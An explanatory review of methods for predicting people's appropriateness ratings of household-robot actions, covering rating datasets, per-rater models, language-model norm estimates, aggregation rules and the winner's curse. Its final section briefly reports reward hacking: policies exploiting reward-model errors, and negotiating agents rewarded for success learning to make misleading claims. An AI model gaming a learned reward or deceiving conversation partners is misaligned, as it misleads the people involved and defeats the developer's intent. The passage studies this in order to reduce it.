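A model can also predict five probabilities, p_1 to p_5, one for each score. Developers usually train it with cross-entropy loss, −Σ q_k log p_k, where q_k is the share of raters who gave score k. The loss is smallest when every p_k equals q_k, so the best prediction for the drinks is 40% 1s, 20% 4s and 40% 5s. A developer can calculate the mean, the median or the share of objections from these probabilities, and change the aggregation rule later without training a new model.

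Cross-entropy doesn't use the order of the scores. If a rater gave a 5, the loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to 5, not on whether the rest went to 4 or to 1. With three ratings per scene, that wastes information an ordered-probit model would use.

With squared error, averaging the ratings before training doesn't change the best prediction for a scene, because the average squared error of a prediction c is the variance of the ratings plus (mean − c)². Averaging does change the reported error. Predicting the mean of 3.2 for the drinks gives an RMSE of 1.83 against the five individual scores and zero against their mean, so two papers' errors are comparable only if they used the same target.

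### The MANNERS-DB models of 2022

Tjomsland and colleagues trained small neural networks on the living-room ratings. The networks passed the 29 features through a single layer of 800 units and output a predicted score ŷ and a predicted variance σ² for each of the 16 actions, or 32 numbers in total. The researchers used about 8,500 individual annotations for training and kept 100 scenes for testing.

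The part of the loss that measures prediction error is

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + (1/2) log σ².

The network can shrink the first term by predicting a large variance, but this makes the second term grow. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. For the drinks, with ŷ at 3.2, the loss is 1.68 if σ² is 1, 1.11 if it is 3.36 and 1.32 if it is 10. Training therefore pushes the network to predict a high variance where raters disagree, even though it is given no target variance.

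Dividing by σ² means that an error in the predicted mean adds less to the loss where the variance is high. The invented vacuuming scores had a variance of only 0.16, so an error there counts 21 times as much as an error of the same size for the drinks. Because the same weights have to fit all the scenes, the network will tend to be least accurate about the actions people disagree on most.

One of the two kinds of network was Bayesian, which means that it learned a range of plausible values for each weight. Tjomsland and colleagues ran it 100 times per scene, drawing new weights each time, and split the total uncertainty in two:

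total variance ≈ (variance of the 100 predicted scores) + (average of the 100 predicted variances).

The first part, epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data and is measured by the variance of the predictions across runs. If four runs predict 3.0, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.4, the variance is 0.02, and if they predict 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, it is 1.25. More ratings of similar scenes would reduce this uncertainty. The second part, aleatoric uncertainty, is supposed to come from raters' disagreement, and more ratings would improve the estimate of it without reducing it.

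Tjomsland and colleagues give examples in which the first part was higher for unusual scenes, as it should be. They also found that the Bayesian network marked 89% of its inaccurate predictions as uncertain, compared with 5% for a common alternative method. But neither of their two measures, as printed, counts false alarms, so a network that marked every prediction as uncertain would have scored perfectly on both.

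The predicted variances were meant to reflect disagreement among raters, but they showed no sign of it on the real ratings. Tjomsland and colleagues attribute this to high agreement among the raters, which is hard to reconcile with single-rater ICCs of 0.34 and below. Perhaps raters disagreed about equally over most actions, so no action stood out. When the researchers replaced the answers for seven actions with 1s in half the data and 5s in the other half, the predicted variance did follow the disagreement in their example scene. That is the most extreme split the scale allows, so the result is weak evidence that the model can detect ordinary differences of opinion.

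### Errors when actions are learned together and in sequence

The table gives the average RMSE over all 16 actions on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Training | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| All actions together | 0.463 | 0.480 |
| Eight circle actions, then eight arrow actions | 0.600 | 0.530 |
| One action at a time | 0.968 | 0.630 |

The ordinary network did slightly better than the Bayesian one when trained on all the actions at once, but it forgot more when trained on them in sequence. In the two-step version, its average error, calculated from the published errors, rose from 0.45 to 0.71 for the circle actions, which it learned first, but only from 0.48 to 0.49 for the arrow actions. The Bayesian network limited this forgetting by making smaller changes to weights that already had low uncertainty.

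Forgetting can't explain the whole increase in the last row. Tjomsland and colleagues point out that the networks had only about an eighth as many ratings for each action when learning one action at a time. Less data would have increased the error even without forgetting.

### What an RMSE of 0.46 is worth

A model could have an RMSE of less than half a point on a five-point scale even if it ignored the scene. If it always predicted an action's overall average, its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the action's mean ratings across scenes, which would be low if those means hardly varied.

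The earlier estimates from the ICCs give a rough idea of this baseline. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.2 within a scene, they put that of the scenes' true means at 0.82 for vacuuming and 0.25 for carrying cold food. Combining these with the sampling error of a 15-rater average gives the last column:

| Action (circle) | Ordinary network's RMSE | RMSE of one fixed guess |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 0.493 | about 0.88 |
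| Carrying cold food | 0.402 | about 0.40 |

Under these assumptions, the network learned a lot about vacuuming and almost nothing about cold food, even though its error was lower for cold food. The 1.2 is invented, so the comparison may be somewhat inaccurate. Papers should report the real standard deviations next to the RMSE.

*Federated Learning of Socially Appropriate Agent Behaviours in Simulated Home Environments* (Checker, Churamani and Gunes, 2024) later used the same ratings and 29 features in a setting where several simulated robots train on their own data and share only their weights. With two robots and plain averaging of the weights, the RMSE was 0.468 and the correlation with the human averages was 0.445, so the predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation between scenes. A fixed guess would have had an RMSE of roughly 0.52, about 0.05 points worse than the model.

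One measure can also improve while the other gets worse. When Checker and colleagues added slightly altered copies of the scenes to the training set, the RMSE improved to 0.460 but the correlation fell to 0.421.

Models given the image instead of a list of features do slightly better at best. Churamani, Checker and colleagues (2024) trained such models with squared error in *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning*. The paper reported RMSEs from 0.41 to 0.55 and correlations from 0.36 to 0.59 when the models did not have to learn in sequence.

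These correlations are less bad than they look, because the human averages are noisy too. Even a model that predicted every scene's true mean exactly would correlate with the panel's averages only at the square root of ICC(1,k), which is 0.92 for vacuuming, 0.60 for cold food, and about 0.76 on average over the 16 actions. So 0.59 is a decent result, with room for improvement.

Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so a model that scored everything exactly one point too high would still have a perfect correlation. The same limitation applied to the comparison of 1974 and 2023 ratings.

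### Asking a language model for the average

A large language model can predict ratings without any training on them. In May 2025, Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to estimate, using up to two decimals, the average rating that people from the United States would give each of the 555 American scenarios. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the mean ratings. The mean absolute error was 0.68 on the 0-to-9 scale, or about 0.3 on a 1-to-5 scale.

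In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models. The last column shows how many of the 555 participants had ratings that were, on average, further from the mean than the model's estimates.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

GPT-5 explained 91% of the variance, slightly more than GPT-4.5, but had a larger error. It better predicted which scenarios people find more appropriate, but its scores were further from the actual ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82% and often repeated the same few numbers, such as 4.25 and 6.75. A robot that relied on it would get the same score for many actions that people rate differently.

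The comparison is unfair to the participants because they gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the average. In the drinks example, a rater who scored the action 1 but knew that the average was 3.2 would be off by 2.2 points. With about 40 ratings per scenario, a standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2, so a typical rating is around 1.6 points from the mean. People who knew every average exactly but answered with their own opinion would still have had larger errors than all four models.

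Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but defend the comparison by arguing that an appropriateness rating mainly reflects a shared norm and only partly a personal preference. This may be nearly true of belching in church, but the defence is weaker for scenarios where people want different things, and the spread of the ratings suggests there are quite a few of these. Decimals also helped the models, but only a little, since GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants when the researchers rounded its estimates.

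The same four researchers ran a fairer test in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), in which 320 people also had to estimate the averages. Six language models still clearly outperformed the average person, though this doesn't mean they outperformed everyone. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though the question was about a population average.

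### Errors that several models share

People rated reading in church at 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also underestimated it. Strimling and colleagues suggest that these models interpreted this as being absorbed in a book during the service, while the raters thought of hymns and scripture. GPT-5 overrated it by 1.62 points. All four models underrated mumbling at the movies, which people rated 4.00, by between 2.1 and 3.0 points. This may be because "mumble" is usually a criticism, although mumbling may be the politest way to talk in a cinema. These explanations are guesses, as the researchers say, because nobody examined how the models reached their answers.

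Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of about 0.49. This limits what a developer can gain by asking several models. If m models have errors of the same size and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average, as a fraction of one model's error, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m).

Because the models' errors are correlated (ρ = 0.49), averaging four models reduces the error by about 21%, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than 30%. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging four models would halve the error and averaging a hundred would cut it by 90%.

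People's mistakes are much less correlated with each other than models' mistakes are. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, averaging the models' estimates improved them little, while averaging people's estimates improved them dramatically. Combining estimates from people and models worked substantially better than using either alone, because the two make different mistakes. A human panel is therefore still useful even if each member is less accurate than the model, and agreement between three language models is weak evidence that they are right.

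### Other countries and other decades

The results for American norms don't carry over well to other countries, as the comparison with 90 societies showed. Eriksson and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results date from September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic already had newer models. Within a society, the models' estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. For a single scenario across societies, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models predict fairly well that people find singing less appropriate in a library than at a party, but they are poor at predicting how countries differ in their views of singing on a bus.

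The models did best on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlations across societies were 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour than over ordinary behaviour. If so, household robots are at a disadvantage, since most of what they do is ordinary. Prompting in the local language helped a bit, but none of the models recovered, in English or Arabic, the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whose participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

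The models also did less well against individuals than in the American study, even though their estimates of the average were again compared with people's own ratings. In the average society, GPT-5.4 was closer to the mean than 46% of respondents, and Claude Opus 4.6 was closer than 82%. GPT-5.4's figure ranged from 2% in one society to 92% in another. It did poorly partly because it scored behaviours 0.64 points too low on average, on a scale five points wide. A developer could correct this bias with a small local survey.

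Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a similar weakness in research on moral values, where language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of other countries.

Language models are also bad at estimating how norms have changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked models to estimate ratings for the present and for 2003, and compared the implied changes with those between the two international surveys. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right for 56% of the scenarios. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with 65%. GPT-5 got the direction right for 52%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 50% and GPT-5.4 for 46%. A developer who wants to know whether a ten-year-old dataset is out of date should therefore survey people rather than ask a model.

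### Whether predictions can replace raters

A language model is a cheap way to estimate the consensus on familiar behaviour in the United States, and it is probably accurate enough for many purposes. Ratings of robot actions are harder to predict. None of these tests included questions about robots, and there may be little text from which a model could learn how people feel about a robot carrying a table past them.

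A team can have a model predict the scores for every scene and pay raters to score a random sample. Suppose it wants the average appropriateness of vacuuming over 3,000 scenes and can afford panels for 100. Averaging the panels' ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.088, based on the standard deviation of 0.88 estimated above. The team could instead average the model's predictions for all 3,000 scenes, then add the average of the panel's rating minus the model's prediction in the 100 rated scenes. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.49, like the 2022 network's errors for vacuuming, the standard error falls to about 0.049. Raters alone would have to score more than 300 scenes to match that. For cold food, where the network was no better than a fixed guess, adding the predictions would not reduce the standard error.

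This correction works for averages over many scenes. It wouldn't fix the prediction for one unusual scene, and a model can't be relied on to identify such scenes. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared models with 727 Americans who had rated 144 moral scenarios, and found that the models' estimates of their own errors were poorly calibrated. The models were better at estimating how confusing people would find a scenario. A team could use those estimates to find badly written scenarios before paying people to rate them.

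Models can also provide some information about how much people disagree, depending on the prompt. The common method is to ask a model for its rating many times and treat the answers as different people's, but they vary much less than human ratings do. Dillion and colleagues got closer to the human distributions by asking the model to estimate them directly, for example by giving the standard deviation or the percentage of people who would choose each score. Their scenarios were about morality, so the method still needs testing on scenarios about everyday manners and robots.

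Disagreement within a country is worth checking separately, because a model can match the majority and still misjudge how divided people are. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that judgements varied considerably within the same country. They also report that comparing a model with the majority's choice and comparing it with people's uncertainty capture different aspects of how well it matches them.

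An accurate estimate that 40% of people would object to a robot carrying drinks still doesn't show who those people are. They might be parents of small children, people who dislike robots or a random mix, and a robot would need to treat these cases differently. Telling these cases apart requires ratings linked to the people who gave them, which is the kind of data StARS uses.

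## Predicting individual raters instead of the average

MannersDB+ records which of its 444 raters gave each score, so a model can learn that one rater wants robots kept away from food and another likes nearly everything robots do. StARS learns such differences with a method from recommender systems, the software that suggests films and products. It treats raters as the users and scenes as the items.

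### How StARS predicts one person's score

Each rater scored about 21 of the 3,000 scenes, so a table with a row for every rater and a column for every scene would be more than 99% empty. Film services have similar gaps, and they estimate a user's missing ratings from those of users with similar tastes.

Ozbey and colleagues give each rater, each scene and each of the nine actions a vector, which is a list of numbers. All the vectors have the same length. The numbers have no preset meaning. They start at random values, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the known scores. All nine actions share the same rater and scene vectors, because separate vectors for each action would have too few scores to learn from.

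A network also computes a second vector for each scene from its features, such as the number of people. This network first learns to predict scores by itself, and then the whole system trains together. Finally, there is a general offset, an offset for each scene and an offset for each rater, which absorbs leniency. The formula is

predicted score = Σ_k [p_k (q_k + h_k) + h_k] r_k + b_rater + b_scene + b,

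where k runs through the positions in the vectors, p is the rater's vector, q the scene's, h the one computed from the scene's features, and r the action's. The second h_k adds a prediction that is the same for every rater, which helps when the model knows little about the person.

Here is an invented example with vectors of two numbers, in which Ana and Ben look at the same party:

| Vector | First number | Second number |
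|---|---|---|
| Scene, from its features (h) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Scene, learned from its ratings (q) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ana (p) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Ben (p) | −1 | 1 |
| Carrying drinks (r) | 1 | −1 |
| Vacuuming (r) | −1 | 0 |

For Ana and the drinks, the first position gives (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.8) × 1 = 1.3 and the second gives (−1 × 0.5 + 0.4) × −1 = 0.1, for a total of 1.4. If the general offset is 3, the scene's is 0.1 and Ana's is 0.2, her predicted score is 4.7. Ben's offset is −0.2. The same steps give the other three scores:

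| Rater | Carrying drinks | Vacuuming |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.4 + 3.3 = 4.7 | −1.3 + 3.3 = 2.0 |
| Ben | −1.1 + 2.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 2.9 = 3.1 |

A robot alone with Ana would carry drinks, and a robot alone with Ben would vacuum.

To test StARS, Ozbey and colleagues hid a fifth of the annotations and predicted them from the rest. Their strongest base model, which used only the scene's features, had an RMSE of 1.26 against individual ratings. StARS reduced this to 1.09 and raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.31 to 0.57. It lowered the RMSE by 0.14 to 0.18 for each of the five base models they tried.

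The gain was smaller on SocNav1, where raters scored a robot's position on a floor plan. StARS raised the best base model's correlation from 0.92 to 0.94. SocNav1's 12 raters had written guidelines, which probably reduced personal differences.

### Leniency or taste

Ozbey and colleagues don't report how much of the gain comes from the rater offsets and how much from the vectors. This matters because the offsets have little effect on what a robot does. Ana's offset applies to every action, so if she became a full point stricter, her scores would fall to 3.7 and 1.0, and drinks would still score higher. (StARS rescales each action's scores before training, so an offset can shift some actions slightly more than others.) Leniency would matter mainly for a robot that acts only when a score reaches some minimum.

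Leniency could in principle explain the whole gain. The squared error fell by 0.40, from about 1.59 to 1.19. If raters' general levels had a standard deviation of 0.63 points, correcting for them would account for this drop, since 0.63² is 0.40. That would be an ordinary spread on a five-point scale. Correcting for leniency would also raise the correlation, because Ozbey and colleagues calculated it for each action across all raters.

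Some of the gain may also come from what StARS learned about each scene. The test held out individual annotations rather than whole scenes. Each scene has about three annotations, and for a scene with exactly three, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the other two was in the training data. StARS could therefore usually learn the scene's offset and vector from other people's scores for the same picture. The base models also trained on those scores but had no separate parameters for each scene. A robot in a new room would have no earlier scores of that room to learn from.

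Film ratings suggest that vectors do add something. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest, teams predicted customers' ratings of films from 1 to 5. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives errors for simple averages and offsets, and *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) gives them for models with vectors, on the same set of test ratings:

| Prediction | RMSE |
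|---|---|
| The film's average | 1.053 |
| Film and customer offsets | 0.995 |
| An early model with vectors | 0.93 |
| The best basic models with vectors | 0.90 |

Adding customer offsets reduced the squared error by about 0.12, and the vectors reduced it by a further 0.12 to 0.18. If MannersDB+ were similar, roughly half of the gain would come from differences in taste. But nobody knows whether it is, and a customer's preference for comedies may be easier to learn than a rater's view about mopping near a dog.

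Adjusting for each rater's strictness alone can make predictions much more accurate. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) used an existing program's scores for online comments and chose a personal cut-off for each participant, above which a comment counted as one they wouldn't want to see. Average accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.37 for a single cut-off. This comparison overstates the benefit of personal cut-offs, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same ratings. For about a fifth of participants, the best cut-off rejected every comment.

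Separating the effects in StARS would not be hard, since the code is public. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026), which is about film recommendations, starts from a model with offsets and no vectors. Researchers could do the same with MannersDB+, then add an offset for each pairing of rater and action, and add the vectors last. The pairing offsets are necessary because a rater's vector can also capture a dislike of vacuuming in any scene. The test should use scenes with no ratings in the training data.

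### Using people's reasons

StARS needs earlier ratings from each person. GRACE (2024) instead uses the person's reasons for their scores in the current scene.

GRACE first sorts scenes by how much people are likely to disagree. Its developers calculated the variance of the scores for each action in each scene, then used clustering to split the scenes into a "certain" group with low variances and an "uncertain" group with high ones. Because a new scene has no ratings, they trained classifiers to predict its group from its features.

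For scenes classed as certain, GRACE uses a language model's scores unchanged. It gives the model a description of the scene and averages the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For scenes classed as uncertain, another network corrects these scores using the rater's reasons, which the developers had coded into seven categories such as safety and crowding.

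Predicting disagreement was difficult. In *GRACE*, nine people guessed whether raters would agree on 100 scenes from MANNERS-DB, and eleven did the same for 100 scenes from MannersDB+. Their accuracy, averaged over certain and uncertain scenes, was 0.50 and 0.45, no better than chance. The best classifier reached 0.64 on MANNERS-DB but only 0.56 on MannersDB+. Even at 0.64, a robot would misjudge about a third of scenes, either trusting the language model when people disagree or asking for reasons it didn't need.

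This is partly because the labels are unreliable. If scores were normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from 15 ratings would be about 38% of the true variance. With three ratings, as in MannersDB+, it would be as large as the true variance, so many scenes must have ended up in the wrong group by chance.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) predicted the variance of ratings of text from the item alone, and the predictions correlated moderately with the observed variances. Items that split raters into opposing camps were harder to predict, and models often underestimated the split. These are probably the most important cases for a robot, because some people will strongly object whatever it does.

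GRACE was better at predicting the scores themselves:

| Method | RMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Feature-based network from 2022 | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.52 |

Using the reasons reduced the error among annotations with usable reasons. With GPT-4o, GRACE's network had an RMSE of 1.09, compared with 1.21 for a similar correcting network that ignored the reasons. The five language models had errors between 1.30 and 1.59 by themselves, but the choice of model hardly mattered after correction with reasons, when all five had errors of 1.08 or 1.09.

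However, when GRACE predicts a person's scores, it is given the reasons that person wrote to explain them. Someone who writes that the robot is dangerously close to a child has already revealed that some of their scores are low. In a home, the robot would have to ask the resident before acting, and a hurried answer may be less informative. It would also have to keep asking, because GRACE doesn't build up a record of each person.

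The errors of 1.09 for StARS and 1.10 for GRACE are not directly comparable because the tests were different. GRACE's developers kept all the ratings of a picture together when they divided the data, so GRACE was tested on pictures that were not in its training data.

### Why 0.46 and 1.09 are not comparable

The 2022 network had an RMSE of 0.46 in its original test, but *GRACE* reports 1.21 for the same design, mainly because the two tests predict different things. Tjomsland and colleagues compared predictions with the average score from about 15 raters. *GRACE* pairs each person's scores with that person's reasons, so its targets are individual scores. *Mind the Context* falls in between, using average scores from about three raters.

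Suppose a model's estimate of a scene's true mean is typically off by 0.4 points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 around that mean, as in the earlier examples. The model's RMSE against the average of n raters is then √(0.4² + 1.2² / n).

| Raters per target | RMSE from the formula | Reported RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.46 (Tjomsland and colleagues) |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 (*Mind the Context*, home scenes) |
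| 1 | 1.26 | 1.21 (2022 network in *GRACE*) |

All three figures in the middle column come from the same imaginary model, and they are fairly close to the reported ones. The match is only rough because the 0.46 comes from MANNERS-DB and the other two from MannersDB+, and the model in *Mind the Context* also had to learn its settings one after another.

On these assumptions, even a model that predicted every scene's true mean exactly would have an RMSE of 1.2 against individual ratings. StARS has an RMSE of 1.09, which a model without information about the rater could not achieve. Its error also has a lower limit, because people don't always give the same answer twice. If a third of the variation within a scene came from people changing their answers from week to week, roughly as in the moral dilemmas described earlier, no model could get below about 0.69.

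### Juries of predicted people

The idea of modelling each rater is older than StARS. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 107,620 online comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model combined a language model's representation of the comment with vectors for the rater and the rater's groups, such as age group or political affiliation. All the test comments were new to the model, but their raters had also rated comments in the training data.

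| Model | Mean absolute error against individuals |
|---|---|
| One prediction for everyone | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and individuals | 0.61 |

Group membership explained only a small part of the differences between people. The model with a single prediction was less accurate for some groups than for others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. With individual vectors, these errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62.

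The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws people who fit it from the dataset, predicts each one's score and takes the mean. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median, so that a few unusual jurors don't decide the result. The makeup can also depend on the comment, with more women for a comment about women.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data. They reversed about 14% of a standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual. A robot's developer could use the same method to predict how parents of small children would rate a scene, if the dataset recorded which raters were parents of small children.

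*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements task, a 2025 contest that tested how well such predictions work on other subjects. Teams predicted both individual judgements of texts and the distribution of judgements. The baseline in the table always gives the most common answer. For the two rating scales, the errors are fractions of the scale's length.

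| Judgement | Baseline error | Best error |
|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a reply is (1 to 6) | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (−5 to 5) | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether a reply is ironic (yes or no) | 0.316 | 0.289 |

For sarcasm, the average error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.8. The gain for paired questions was large because the same four people rated all 500 pairs and explained their ratings, and the three leading systems used those explanations, much as GRACE does. For irony, which had 506 raters, only the winning system was clearly better than the baseline.

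Predicting individuals' answers also helped with predicting distributions. The three leading systems predicted each person's answer first and then combined the answers. For sarcasm, the best predictions differed from the real distributions by about 0.75 points per rating, compared with 1.17 for the baseline. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second overall, which predicted each person's answers by showing a language model examples of how that person had rated other texts.

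Such examples greatly improved the winning team's predictions, while information about age, gender and similar traits had a negligible effect. A team with a smaller model did find nationality and ethnicity useful. But everyone in the test had also supplied training data, so the contest shows little about how well these systems would predict a stranger's ratings.

### New users, guests and bad tastes

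A robot that arrives in a new home has no ratings from the people living there. StARS could start with a rater vector and offset of zero, which would give everyone the same prediction, and residents could then rate some pictures. If leniency explained its whole gain on MannersDB+, the remaining variance would be about three times the variance from leniency (1.19 against 0.40). Then n independent ratings would remove about n / (n + 3) of the squared error due to leniency. Three ratings would remove half of it, and twelve would remove 80%. Learning someone's taste for particular actions would probably take longer.

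Asking residents their age or religion is a poor way to predict their individual ratings. In the toxicity study, choosing a cut-off for each demographic group changed accuracy by between −3% and 21%, while personal cut-offs improved it by 86%. Ozbey and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead learn from corrections and interruptions, but they haven't tested this. It would be more convenient than a questionnaire, but the robot could mistake an interruption for disapproval when a resident stops the vacuuming only to hear the phone.

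Predicting individual ratings also requires storing data about each person. StARS uses no demographic data, but it stores what each person finds acceptable. Jury learning also needs demographic data, and Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could uncover private traits, such as sexual orientation, by matching the dataset with other records. They recommend telling raters about this risk.

When several people are in the room, the robot still needs one of the aggregation rules discussed earlier to choose an action from their personal scores. For Ana and Ben together, drinks have the higher mean (3.25 versus 2.55), but vacuuming has the higher minimum (2.0 versus 1.8).

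Guests make this harder because the robot knows the hosts' tastes but can only predict an average person's score for a guest, and average predictions are rarely extreme. A host and a guest might hate the vacuum equally but have predicted scores of 1.2 and 2.8. Under a rule that protects whoever objects most, the robot would protect the host and overlook the guest. It would help to ask the guest, or to act more cautiously when a prediction is uncertain.

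An AI system shouldn't follow every preference it can predict. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist model. Similarly, a household robot could learn that its owner approves when it ignores the cleaner or follows a teenager from room to room, and a more accurate model of the owner would make the robot better at satisfying those wishes.

A company could use personalisation to avoid blame by saying that the owner's ratings made the robot behave as it did. Gordon and colleagues see the same risk when an online platform blames its jury for a decision, and they argue that the organisation deploying the system remains responsible for its decisions.

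## Choosing actions from scores, and what crowd approval can justify

A robot with a predicted score for every action still needs a rule for deciding what to do. Suppose it is at a birthday party and its model makes these predictions (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate action | Predicted mean | Standard error | Cautious estimate | Raters expected to give a 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in the cake with lit candles | 4.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 10% |
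| Serve drinks | 4.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 25% |
| Start a conversation | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4% |
| Wait | 3.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 5% |
| Vacuum | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 90% |

The cautious estimate is the predicted mean minus two standard errors. The cake has a large standard error because the training scenes contained almost no lit candles. The same predictions lead to different behaviour under different rules:

| Rule | What the robot does |
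|---|---|
| Take the highest score | Carries in the cake |
| Rule out anything below 3.5 | May carry the cake, serve drinks or talk |
| Rule out any cautious estimate below 3.5, then take the highest score | Serves drinks |
| The same, but ask a person if over 20% would give a 1 or 2 | Asks before serving drinks |
| Use the scores as a reward in training | Becomes more likely to carry cakes at future parties |

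A floor only excludes actions, so the robot needs another way to choose among the rest, such as following the owner's request. The floor of 3.5 also excludes waiting, so a robot that applied it strictly would have no permitted action in a room where every action scored badly. Developers therefore need to exempt waiting or specify another fallback.

The cautious estimate guards against gaps in the data, but it doesn't resolve disagreement. A quarter of raters don't want the robot serving drinks, and more data wouldn't remove their objection. Asking a person can address this, but only if the model can predict when people would disagree. GRACE's classifiers were barely better than chance at this on one dataset. A robot that keeps asking would also annoy the host, and the host can't speak for every guest.

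### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the action with the highest predicted score also tends to select one whose score is too high. Suppose a robot compares ten actions that all have a true mean rating of 3.0, and its prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the chosen action's predicted score averages 3.0 + 1.54 × 0.5, or about 3.8. That score makes the action look fairly welcome, even though its true mean rating is 3.0.

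Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse with more candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which is about choosing among a language model's answers, gives √(2 log N) as an upper limit on the average of the largest of N draws. In this example, the winner would average about 4.25 with 100 candidates and 4.6 with 1,000.

A floor doesn't prevent this. Each of the ten actions has a 16% chance of getting a predicted score above the floor of 3.5, so at least one will pass about 82% of the time, although none should. Even with one candidate, an action that passes by mistake will have a predicted score of about 3.76 on average, which looks safe. If the robot subtracts two standard errors from each predicted score before applying the floor, the chance that any of the ten passes drops to about 1%.

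In practice some actions really are better than others, and then the highest score is partly luck and partly merit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. When the scores come from data that earlier choices haven't already used, the winner's score overstates its true value by an average of

(1 − h²) σ κ,

where h² is the share of the variation in predicted scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the predicted scores, and κ is the average of the largest draw (1.54 for ten candidates). If the actions' true means also have a standard deviation of 0.5, then h² is 0.5 and σ is 0.71. The winner looks 1.09 points better than the average action and is really 0.54 points better.

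Choosing the highest score is still worthwhile if all the predictions are equally reliable, because the robot picks a good action and only overestimates its score. When some predictions are much less reliable than others, as with the cake, the robot chooses the actions with unreliable predictions too often. A developer can correct for this by moving each prediction towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. If true scores vary around 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the cake's 4.3 shrinks to about 3.6 and the drinks' 4.1 only to about 4.0, so the drinks now score higher.

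A team can check how appropriate people find a robot's choices by having new raters score the actions it chose. The new raters' errors did not affect which actions were chosen, so their average would not have the upward bias of the scores used to choose them.

### When the score becomes a reward

Training against a learned reward repeats this selection many thousands of times. A developer first trains a reward model to predict people's scores, then adjusts a robot or chatbot so that its actions get higher predicted scores. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), optimizing against a model can systematically exploit its errors, even if the model was highly accurate on its training data. For example, if a reward model overrates anything done next to a sofa, a household robot might learn to do its tasks there.

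In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models hold conversations in which each had a private goal. GPT-4o then read each conversation and scored how much each remark had contributed. A reward model learned to predict these social scores from the conversation so far, and the researchers trained the final language model to make remarks with high predicted scores.

Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help win a negotiation, so rewarding only success can encourage misleading claims. They therefore also scored remarks for qualities such as maintaining the relationship, and report that using several kinds of score reduces reward hacking, which is earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The trained model averaged 7.17 for reaching its goals in hard scenarios and 8.31 over all scenarios. A language model also gave these scores, so they don't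 by themselves show that people would find the conversations more appropriate.

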